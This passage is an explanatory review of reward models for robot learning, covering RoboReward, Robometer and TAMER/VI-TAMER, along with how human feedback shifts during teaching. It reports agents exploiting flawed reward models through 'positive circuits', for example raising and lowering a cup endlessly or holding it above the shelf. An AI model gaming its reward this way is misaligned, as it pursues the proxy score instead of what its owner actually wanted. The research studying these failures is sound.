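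One human annotator checked each example in the benchmark after watching the video and seeing the instruction, the proposed score, the scoring rules and GPT-5 mini's written reasons for accepting the score. Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that annotators rejected. This should remove glaring mistakes, but reading a plausible justification may make annotators more inclined to agree with it, and discarding disputed cases may make the test easier than real use.

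A reward model's accuracy on recordings matters only if it helps a robot learn. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between this accuracy and the success of the resulting policy. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using a score at the end of each attempt as the only reward. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

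| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The order agrees with the benchmark, though two tasks and two models are too few to establish much of a pattern. Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to spot. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, its description listed the objects correctly but included a grasp and a pull that had not happened.

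### Learning from comparisons that nobody made

RoboReward scores a finished attempt, whereas the model presented in *Robometer* (March 2026) scores every frame, so a robot can get credit for lifting a cup before the cup reaches the shelf. Its developers started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and showed it eight frames of each video. They assumed that progress rises steadily during a successful demonstration, so the fourth of eight frames gets a target of 4/8, or 0.5.

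That assumption fails for unsuccessful attempts. If a robot carries a cup halfway to the shelf, drops it and picks it up again, nobody can read its progress off a clock, and having people label every frame would cost too much. It is much easier to tell that the attempt was worse than a successful one. The developers therefore added comparisons to the training, which minimizes the sum of three losses:

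$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress loss penalizes frame scores that differ from their targets, the preference loss penalizes picking the worse of two videos, and the success loss penalizes wrong predictions of whether the robot has finished the task by a given frame. When the model compares two videos, it processes them together. Scoring them separately and comparing the scores, as the Bradley-Terry model does, worked much worse in the developers' tests.

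A program, not a person, labels which of two videos is better, using three kinds of pairs. One kind shows two attempts at the same instruction with different known outcomes, such as a success and a failure. Another shows two different tasks, but the model is given the instruction for only one of them. The program marks the video that matches the instruction as better, and the other video gets a progress target of 0 in every frame, however well the robot did the task it shows.

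The third kind uses rewound video, in which a successful recording plays forward to some point and then runs backward for a while. A robot that had put a cup on the shelf then seems to take it off, so the progress targets rise and then fall. The comparison treats the ordinary forward version as the better one. Rewinding is an easy way to show the model what undoing progress looks like, and leaving it out hurt performance more than leaving out either of the other kinds.

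Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The number of separate attempts may be lower, because the developers could count an attempt once for each camera that filmed it. About 80% of the trajectories come from collections the developers class as expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that mix successes and failures, and almost three-quarters of those trajectories are simulated. Robometer therefore had many real examples of success to learn from, but much of its training on failure relied on simulations and edited video.

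### Why a score can rise with time and still be wrong

The developers report two measures that sound similar but detect different things. One, value order correlation, is the correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a successful video and the frames' times in the video. It ranges from −1 to 1. A model whose scores rise in a straight line from start to finish gets 1, but so would a model that ignored the robot and only estimated how much time had passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that measures of this type mainly test whether a model recovers chronological order.

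Kendall's tau tests whether a model ranks whole attempts correctly. The version used here, tau-a, takes every pair of attempts at a task that differ in quality and calculates

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs the model puts in the right order, $D$ is the number it puts in the wrong order and $N$ is the total number of pairs. Suppose a robot fails to shelve a cup, then gets it onto the edge of the shelf, then shelves it properly, and the model gives these attempts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. It has ordered two pairs correctly and one wrongly, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Random scores would average about 0.

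The developers collected new test recordings at three institutions, in rooms that did not appear in the training data of any compared model. The main text gives a total of 976 recordings, but the robot datasets in the appendix add up to 571. Robometer's tau was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. If there were no ties, these figures would mean the models ordered about 82%, 75% and 74% of pairs correctly. Ties probably lowered RoboReward's tau, because a model with only five possible scores will often give two attempts the same score, and a tied pair adds to $N$ but not to $C$.

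When Robometer's developers trained it on RoboReward's smaller dataset, its tau was 0.55, so roughly a third of its lead over the smaller RoboReward model came from the method and the rest from the additional data. They also removed parts of the full training to see what each contributed.

| What the model learned from | Value order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average score gap between success and failure |
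|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while tau doubles. A model trained only on steady progress through successful videos gives scores that rise at the right rate, but it gives failures nearly the same final score as successes. This would be a serious defect in training, because the final scores would give a robot little reason to prefer shelving the cup to dropping it next to the shelf.

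### Training and monitoring real robots

The main test of Robometer on a real robot began with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts to lift a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table. A small learning program steered the policy, while Robometer scored its steps and determined when the bowl was on the table. Success rose to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward was the reward model. Those rates represent 17 and 11 successes in 20 trials each, so luck may account for some of the gap.

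The training records support the comparison more strongly. RoboReward signaled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were wrong, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Each wrong signal ended the attempt early and rewarded whatever the robot had just done. Robometer signaled success 18 times, always correctly.

A second task had two stages, putting a corncob in a pot and then putting the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not rise with RoboReward, which often marked the first stage as complete when the corn had landed near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid. RoboReward was at some disadvantage because Lee and colleagues built it to score finished attempts, not to detect the moment of success. These results also come from Robometer's own developers; a later section covers independent tests of both models.

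This training needed no human scoring, but a person had to put the bowl back in the rack after every attempt. An owner who is away at work can't do that, so a dish robot that has shelved a cup would have to put it back in the dishwasher itself to practice again.

A frame-by-frame score can also warn the owner of trouble. The developers flagged a failure when predicted progress clearly fell over a short stretch of video, unless the model also predicted success. They counted all other attempts as successes and tested this rule on 100 attempts by a robot arm, 70 of which had failed. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of failures that were caught. Robometer averaged 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74. Because most attempts had failed, a detector that flagged every one would get about 0.82 overall, so the underlying rates are more informative.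 On average across seven tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures and raised a false alarm on 30% of successes, compared with 69% and 37% for RoboReward.

### Labels from the clock

Some developers have relied entirely on labels based on time, because these require only a successful recording and its instruction, while comparisons require recordings with known outcomes. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled recordings from 24 sources, took 11 frames at equal intervals from each, and labeled them from 0.0 at the start to 1.0 at the end. They used these labels to train one model to estimate progress, another to detect whether the task is complete, and a third to identify which of two moments is closer to the goal.

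In a simulator, training with the progress model raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, the largest gain from any of the three reward models. Robometer raised it to 57.4%, and RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. The simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by one to three points, so the order of the top two reward models is uncertain. Adding the three models' rewards together left the success rate about where it started. The progress model took about a third of a second to score an image, so it scored only every tenth step, and the policy kept the same reward in between.

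On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores to select practice data. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, discarded those with low progress, cut some of the others short just after their best moment, and trained the robot to imitate what remained. Success rates rose by 12 to 80 percentage points on all four tasks. When an ordinary vision-language model did the scoring, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, evidently because the model selected the wrong attempts to copy. It did slightly better than the specialized model at pulling a tissue from a box.

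Time labels can misstate a robot's progress. If a robot spends half of a recording lining up a cup with a narrow gap on the shelf, that stretch counts as half the task, even though the cup barely moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress comes in jumps and plateaus, and that a model should distinguish slow, useful work from no progress.

Percentages also depend on the length of the recording. A robot three seconds from shelving a cup is at 50% in a six-second video and at 95% in a one-minute video. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RynnValue*, a model that predicts the remaining time in seconds. They trained it on more than 7,000 hours of video in about three million clips, sampling the frames at irregular intervals and shuffling them so that the model couldn't simply count them. Although RynnValue learned from no comparisons, it had a tau of 0.70 on Robometer's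 test set, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier model trained on comparisons. With RynnValue supplying the reward during practice, a real robot succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% with the strongest alternative. Remaining time is a sensible measure when the owner wants speed, but less so when they want something handled slowly, such as wine glasses.

RynnValue, an industrial system from Alibaba, ultimately derives its reward from the timestamps on other people's recordings. According to *Robometer*, the company Physical Intelligence also trained a model to estimate the distance to the goal for π\*0.6, its policy that learns from experience.

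Developers still disagree about whether a reward model needs failures in its training data. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses only successful demonstrations. Its model predicts how a scene should change if the task is going well, and scores the robot by how closely the actual change matches. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), by contrast, presents a model that also predicts the type of failure, its outcome and whether the robot is recovering. Robometer's results suggest that including failures helps, at least for a model that otherwise learns from elapsed time.

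### Recorded success and personal approval

Few of the labels used to train general reward models come from a person who watched the robot and judged what it did. For a typical demonstration, an operator steered the robot and somebody kept the recording. This suggests that they thought it an adequate example of the instruction, but nobody scored it. The score of 5 that Lee and colleagues give to demonstrations and the steadily rising progress labels in Robometer's training are assumptions about what the operator would have said.

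Robometer's developers needed some human judgment because operators often kept recording after the task was done. The developers watched ten videos from each dataset, marked where the robot had finished, and applied a single cutoff to the whole dataset. This took about two minutes per dataset.

Other labels came from models, including GPT-5 mini for RoboReward. Robometer's training data includes a collection in which a vision-language model guided the robot and judged whether it had succeeded. Those judgments were so unreliable that the developers filtered them with another vision-language model, which removed 45% of the recordings. A reward model trained on such labels can inherit the labeling model's mistakes. If the labeling model can't tell a cup resting on the shelf from one held just above it, the reward model may not learn the difference either.

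The RoboArena scores come closest to approval, because a person set the task, watched the robot and rated the result. These scores cover less than 2% of Robometer's training trajectories. The raters were also evaluating robot policies and did not have to live with the results as an owner would.

An owner's approval can also depend on things that a record of success leaves out. When Lee and colleagues prepared RoboReward's labels, they told GPT-5 mini to ignore how long the robot took and to treat small errors in an object's orientation as minor. If a robot is told to leave cup handles pointing left and one is slightly off, the attempt probably loses only one point. Zhang and colleagues note that people judging a robot can consider how stable its grip is, whether it touched something it shouldn't have, and preferences that nobody wrote down. Robometer works from images alone, so it can miss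 a weak grip until the object visibly slips, and its developers did not train it to recognize dangerous situations.

### Breadth or the actual user

A general reward model has practical advantages. It is ready to use before its owner has given any feedback, and its training data covers far more objects and mistakes than one household could provide. RoboReward's results also suggest that human judgments from a narrow setting are a poor substitute for this breadth, since training on real failures from a single type of robot did not prepare the model for other types.

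Broad training may also make later, local training more effective. Further training on a dataset of about 10,700 failed and successful robot attempts raised Robometer's tau on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79. An ordinary vision-language model given the same training reached only 0.07. The labels recorded success and failure rather than personal preferences, so the result doesn't show how much feedback a general model would need to learn one owner's preferences. It does suggest that the owner wouldn't have to teach the model to recognize obvious failures, such as a dropped cup.

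One reason to ask the user for rewards is accuracy. In the real-robot experiment by Lee and colleagues, a person's rewards led to 75% success with the toy monkey, compared with 50% for RoboReward. The person gave only a 1 for success and a 0 for anything else, which is less detailed than RoboReward's five levels, so the advantage presumably came from making fewer mistakes. But the person had to judge every attempt. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, which meant at least 86 judgments for one task. An owner might do that for one chore, but probably not for every chore.

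The other reason to ask the owner is that only they know what they want. Longer instructions can help a little. In one example from *Robometer*, the progress scores for making coffee stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose through each stage when it listed the steps. An owner could add that all cup handles should point left. But people often discover such preferences only when they see the result, and by the time the owner opens the cupboard, the model may have scored a day of wrongly turned cups as successes.

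## Learning from a fixed reward model after the teacher has left

Once the owner has left for work, the dish robot can use its frozen model of approval to choose the action with the highest predicted approval now, as TAMER does with its discount factor of 0. Or it can use a discount factor near 1 and plan for the highest total predicted approval.

Robots normally use reward to plan ahead, and engineers who write the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. But in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that earlier projects in which people supplied the reward had nearly all used lower values, from 0 to 0.9. The one exception used 0.99 with steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. No one had previously pointed out or explained this pattern.

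### Positive circuits

Suppose the robot is five steps from shelving the last cup, and the model gives each of those steps +1. The robot could instead raise the cup toward the shelf, which the model scores at +0.6, and lower it again, which scores −0.4 and puts the robot back where it started. Shelving the cup ends the task, and no approval follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

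$$G_{\text{shelve}} = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 \approx 4.90$$

$$G_{\text{loop}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.99 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 10.25$$

The numerator of the second fraction is the value of going around the loop once. The denominator accounts for repeating the loop forever, with each round worth 0.99² as much as the one before because it starts two steps later. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 will therefore keep raising and lowering the cup. With a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and +0.6, and heads for the shelf.

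In this example, looping is worth more than finishing once the discount factor passes about 0.98. The owner could try to prevent this by praising the final step more, but at 0.99 that step would have to be worth about 6.6 instead of 1. At a discount factor of 1, no finite amount of praise is enough, because the loop adds 0.2 each round without limit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point with a total score above zero. Such circuits are likely because people give more praise than blame. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The owner in the example scored each action reasonably, since raising the cup is good and lowering it is slightly bad. The robot goes wrong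 only when it adds the scores up.

Rewards written by engineers can have the same defect. *Fiatlux* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb. It points out that a bulb stays seated once it is in, so rewarding the robot at every step for a seated bulb would reward it for standing there until time ran out.

### Nineteen frozen models

Knox and Stone tested the problem with reward models learned from the feedback of the 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to rock a simulated car out of a valley. They froze each model and used it as the only reward for a new agent, which could learn to plan ahead. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1 with every model. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and they measured its performance over the last 500 attempts.

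With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never got out of the valley. At 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and each agent drove in circuits.

For all 19 models, however, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Anyone who judged progress by the model's scores alone would have concluded that the failing agents were better. At a discount factor of 1, the agents drove well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, and then got rapidly worse. An owner who watched only the early practice could easily have missed the failure.

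The experiment's weakness is that the 19 people had taught short-sighted agents and may have adjusted their feedback to suit them. A person teaching a far-sighted agent might give rewards that are safer to add up. To test this, Knox and Stone needed an agent that planned ahead while a person was teaching it.

### How VI-TAMER plans ahead

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) introduced VI-TAMER, which attaches a planner to TAMER's model of approval, $\hat{R}$. VI-TAMER runs four processes at once. One receives the trainer's presses and divides each among recent steps, as TAMER does. Another waits until a step is too old to receive more credit, then adds it to the training data for $\hat{R}$.

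The third process is the planner. It keeps a number $V(s)$ for every state, which estimates how much discounted approval the agent can collect from there on. It repeatedly goes through all the states and updates each one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The bracket adds the approval for an action to the discounted value of where the action leads. Over repeated sweeps, approval for a distant step spreads back to the states that can lead to it. This procedure is value iteration, the "VI" in VI-TAMER. The fourth process controls the agent by choosing the action with the largest bracketed value at each step.

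Knox and Stone used a maze of 30 squares, small enough for the planner to complete about 40 sweeps during each 0.8-second step. The agent's plan was therefore nearly optimal for the current model of approval, so they could attribute failures to the goal of maximizing approval rather than to poor planning.

The agent in the maze already knew where each move would take it, but a dish robot in a kitchen would have to learn what its actions do. This version of the maze agent also learned from steps that drew no press, labeling them 0. If a robot kept doing this after its owner left, its predictions would gradually move toward 0 wherever it went, so it has to stop learning from these steps to keep the reward model frozen.

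### Teaching a far-sighted agent

Online workers used VI-TAMER to teach a simulated robot frog to find water at the end of the maze. Reaching the water took at least 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each worker an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 workers remained.

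The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents succeeded. The difference between 0 and 1 was far too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0006), though the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Because the maze was so small, Knox and Stone could also search each finished reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83%. (An overview in the 2014 paper gives 86.6%, which does not match that count.)

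Even among teachers who gave more punishment than praise, half produced a reward model with a positive circuit. The seven models without one all came from people whose total praise was less than 0.63 times their total punishment. Some people teaching far-sighted agents succeeded by being this critical, but they could see the frog circling and punish it, which an owner who has left for work can't do.

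### Tasks that end and tasks that continue

Knox and Stone rejected the obvious fix of making every reward negative. This would push the robot to finish as soon as possible, which works only if every possible ending is a good one. Dropping the last cup, for example, also ends the task, and usually sooner than shelving it.

Knox and Stone instead changed what happened at the goal. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the attempt, and later rewards don't count toward it. They made the maze a continuing task, which has no end, by returning the frog to the start each time it reached the water. The planner treated this return as an ordinary move. In the cup example, the five steps of +1 would then lead to another five, and so on. This endless series is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 10.25 for the loop, so the far-sighted robot shelves the cup.

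This works because, in a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of every plan by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so an owner who is generous across the board doesn't change which plan is best. In an episodic task, a positive constant favors plans that last longer. Uneven generosity is a problem in both kinds of task. If the owner praises fiddling with the cup more per step than shelving it, the robot will fiddle with the cup.

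The argument also applies to models trained on comparisons. When the clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how well the model fits the person's choices. But in an episodic task, a far-sighted robot could learn to stall if the constant is positive, or to rush to any ending if it is negative.

People may compare attempts by how far each fell short of the best available decisions, rather than by total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if they do. A model fitted to such comparisons learns each action's optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the rest. A robot that used these scores as advantages could take the highest-scoring action at each step, so the scores, like TAMER's, don't need to be added up.

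In the continuing maze, 19 of 23 far-sighted agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water five times. This was the highest success rate of any group, though the groups with discount factors below 1 did not differ significantly. With a discount factor of 1, where the total reward in an endless task has no limit, 12 of 23 agents succeeded. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

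This approach suits putting away dishes fairly well, because after shelving one cup, the robot can move on to the next. The danger returns with the last cup, because a robot that expects no more reward once the dishwasher is empty has a reason never to empty it. Its planner should therefore also count the reward from putting away tomorrow's dishes.

### What looking ahead is worth

The main reason to accept the risk of a far-sighted robot is that it may work out the goal that the approved steps were leading to. A short-sighted robot needs the teacher to spell out every step.

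Knox and Stone tested this on the agents that had learned the continuing maze. They first started each agent from each of ten squares off the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares. Agents with lower discount factors found it less often, although some may have had less experience of those squares during training.

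Next, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. If a chair blocks the usual cupboard door, a far-sighted dish robot has some chance of going around it, while a short-sighted one will probably keep trying the approved movement. But more than half of the far-sighted agents also failed, even though the maze had only 30 squares and they knew exactly how it worked.

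### When the robot can't plan everything

A real robot has far too many possible states to update them all between steps. Many learning methods concentrate on states near the current one, so Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that explored only possible futures of up to 40 steps from wherever the agent was.

This version did much worse, even in the continuing maze. The median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full planner. Knox and Stone suspect that generous feedback is again the cause. Every state starts with an estimated value of 0, and mostly positive rewards raise the estimates of states the planner updates often. Familiar squares then look better than distant ones, so the agent stays near them and the trainer can't reward steps close to the water.

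In the 19-model experiment, the car also did better in a continuing version of its task than in the episodic version at every discount factor of 0.3 or more. At 0.99 it took an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt. It still did badly above 0.9, because this learning method also concentrated on nearby states.

In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the attempt in the episodic task and returned the frog to the start in the continuing task. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99. The full planner in the continuing task again performed best in every comparison. In the episodic task, however, the limited planner beat the full one, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits, according to Knox and Stone. When a reward model is wrong in this way, improving the planner can reduce the robot's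 performance.

Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use at the time. They suggested far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research topic, since nobody had solved the problem of limited planning. Short-sighted learning still seems the safer default for a fixed reward model learned from an owner's button presses, provided the owner has taught all the steps.

### Adding a task reward

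Some robots have a second source of reward, such as a sensor in the shelf that registers each cup. The owner's approval can then speed up learning while the sensor determines what counts as success. This combination is called TAMER+RL, where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to combine a learned model of human approval with the task reward. They used two frozen models for the car task, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19 trainers. The task reward was −1 for every step until the car got out. Over 500 attempts, the agents learned $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the long-run task reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The table gives the results when the agents started with low estimates, which worked better for most methods.

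| How the agent used predicted approval | Result compared with learning from the task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Added it to the task reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Gave it to the estimate of $Q$ as an extra input | Worse |
| Used it as the starting estimate of $Q$ | Little or no overall gain |
| Added it to $Q$ both when choosing actions and when learning | Better |
| Added an extra action, "do what the trainer would approve most" | Better with the best trainer's model, worse with the typical one |
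| Added it to $Q$ only when choosing actions, with a fading weight | Best |
| Took the most approved action with a fading probability | Second best |
| Rewarded moves to states with higher predicted approval | Little effect |

The best method, later named action biasing, chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[Q(s,a') + \beta \hat{H}(s,a')\right]$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the predicted approval and $\beta$ is a weight that shrinks by 2% after each attempt. DQN-TAMER later used the same kind of sum. The runner-up, control sharing, lets the approval model choose some actions outright. Only these two methods earned more over the whole run than the best trainer's own TAMER agent.

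In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four successful methods on the car task and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best on both. Adding approval to the reward made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at the best weight they tried. Methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they altered what the agent learned about long-run reward.

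### Why influencing a choice differs from adding reward

If approval is part of the reward, the agent sums future approval along with future task reward, and $Q$ includes the value of any positive circuits. Action biasing counts approval only for the action under consideration, and $Q$ still contains only task reward. In effect, task reward keeps its high discount factor while approval gets a discount factor of 0.

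In the 2011 car study by Knox and colleagues, two of the researchers trained agents for ten attempts and then stopped. Agents with approval added to their reward and agents with action biasing both improved quickly during training. Within 50 attempts after training ended, the agents with added approval got drastically worse, and they took about 100 more attempts to recover. The agents with action biasing did not decline this way. They did about as well even with models that would have sent a pure TAMER agent around in circles from some starting points, averaging 99 to 103 steps per attempt, compared with 98 to 104 with sound models.

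A fading weight protects the robot from the owner's errors, but it also removes the owner's influence. In the example at the beginning, the careful route to the shelf had a return of about 0.66, and the hasty route, which breaks one cup in ten, had a return of about 0.73. Suppose the shelf sensor ignores breakage, and the model predicts +0.5 for starting the careful route and −0.5 for the hasty one. With $\beta$ at 1, the robot takes the careful route. If $\beta$ shrinks by 2% after each attempt, it falls below 0.073 after about 130 attempts, and the robot switches to the hasty route. Knox and Stone intended this, because they treat the task reward as the definition of good behavior and approval only as guidance. An owner who cares about something the sensor can't detect would want the weight to stay high.

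Their 2012 system made the fading more selective, so that a trainer could step in at any time. The weight rose in situations similar to those where the trainer had recently taught the agent, and decayed everywhere once teaching stopped. An owner who came home to find the robot mishandling bowls could correct that without immediately overriding what it had learned about cups. In tests with three runs per condition, agents with this system did better than agents without a trainer, though the samples were too small for statistical significance.

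### Using progress scores without creating circuits

The last method in the table had little effect in 2010, but a version of it is now common with models that score a robot's progress. It is called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the predicted progress in state $s$, the robot receives its task reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state counts as having zero progress, as it does in *Event2Reward* (2026), what remains is $-\Phi$ of the starting state, whatever the robot did in between. A loop therefore earns nothing extra, and the best policy stays the same.

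*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that a robot can stall if it is rewarded for the change in progress without a discount factor. Suppose a robot holds a cup at 0.9 progress, and its last move has an 80% chance of completing the task and a 20% chance of smashing the cup, which would reduce progress to 0 for good. Trying has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, while holding still returns 0, so the robot holds still. With properly discounted shaping and a task reward of 1 for success, the expected return from trying is still −0.10. But holding still now gives −0.009 per step, or a discounted total of −0.9 if it goes on forever, so the robot tries.

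Knox and Stone suggested that shaping did little for them because their trainers' feedback seemed to show which action was better in a given state, but not which states were better to be in. Progress models score states directly, so they suit shaping better. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) used an image-based reward model for shaping on top of a simple success signal, and its agents learned several tasks that agents trained on the success signal alone did not.

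Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the robot's existing task reward, even if that reward is wrong. *Event2Reward* and *Rewarding DINO* rely on a separate signal that the task is done. *Robo-Dopamine* instead counts a task as complete when its own model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. If that model gives 0.95 to a cup held just above the shelf, the robot will learn to hold the cup there, and shaping will only help it learn this faster.

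## How people's feedback changes during and after teaching

A reward model can correctly predict all of an owner's past button presses and still be wrong about what the owner wants, because the presses also depend on how the teaching was going at the time. People press "good" partly to encourage a robot that is just starting to learn or to hint at what it should do next, and they may press less once it has learned.

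### What people use praise for

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. The teachers could only use the mouse to send the robot a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened.

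Many of the teachers were trying to communicate something the algorithm could not interpret. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No step of the recipe leaves an empty bowl on the shelf, so they evidently meant that the robot should pick it up next. TAMER would misinterpret such hints too, because it credits each press to steps the robot has already taken. If the owner of a dish robot presses "good" as the gripper hovers near the right cup, hoping it will grasp the cup, the model learns to predict high reward for hovering. Fitting the model more closely to the presses doesn't help, because the record doesn't include what each press was for.

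On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most teachers gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Several teachers said they believed the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that some people stopped punishing the robot because it didn't visibly react. Positive circuits are so common in robots that plan ahead because people praise generously.

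The teachers also changed their methods as they watched the robot. Feedback rose over the first three quarters of the session, until many people were giving about one reward per action, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to decline. In interviews, people said they gave more once they realized that their feedback was helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference. A teacher who presses the same button twice, half an hour apart, may therefore have a different idea each time of what the press does.

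### When praise stops

Over months, feedback can fall even as the learner improves. Cobot, a program that joined conversations in the online text world LambdaMOO, learned from its users' rewards and punishments. In five months it took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and got feedback on 3,171 of them. Its most active teacher, who responded 594 times, liked a word game called a roll call. The policy Cobot learned for her chose roll calls 99% of the time, yet she gave it feedback less and less often. Anyone judging Cobot by its average reward would have concluded that it was getting worse.

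Satisfied users may have seen no reason to keep praising behavior they now expected. Users also got bored, and a joke that was popular when it was new could start to annoy them. The program should keep its behavior if users are satisfied and change it if they are bored, but in both cases the record is missing their feedback.

Suppose the owner of the dish robot praises the first ten cups it sets down gently, then says nothing about the next thirty because gentle handling has become normal. If the robot counts each silence as 0, it treats the owner's satisfaction as indifference, and the average label for setting a cup down gently falls from 1 to 0.25. An awkward grip that once received half the credit for a single press, and has not been used since, now ranks higher at 0.5. The original TAMER avoids this problem by learning only from presses, but VI-TAMER's maze agent counted silence as 0.

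A program can also count silence as approval. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* with 26 people, who judged recorded moves in Pac-Man and stayed silent about 30% of the time. A program that learned with the help of these judgments did better when it treated silence as "good" rather than "bad". This held even when the researchers had told people that the program would treat silence as a sign it could have done better.

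The recorded moves were mostly sensible, however, and a program that assumed all of them were good also did better than one that assumed all were bad. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the play as much as what people meant. Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgments less useful. On one game board, the program averaged 447 points with help from people told this, 462 with help from people given no instructions about silence, and 426 without a teacher. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the best interpretation may vary from teacher to teacher.

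### Praise for a beginner, blame for an expert

Falling feedback could simply mean that people are tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for stronger evidence that people judge an action against the learner's usual behavior. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. A "bad" dog walked straight across them, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

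Each worker watched two runs of one kind, bad, alright or good. In the third run, every dog took the alright route. People who had watched a bad dog gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. The last two averages did not differ significantly, but both differed significantly from the first, so whether people praised or punished the same step in the same place depended on what the dog had done before.

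MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback roughly measures an action's advantage over the learner's current policy:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

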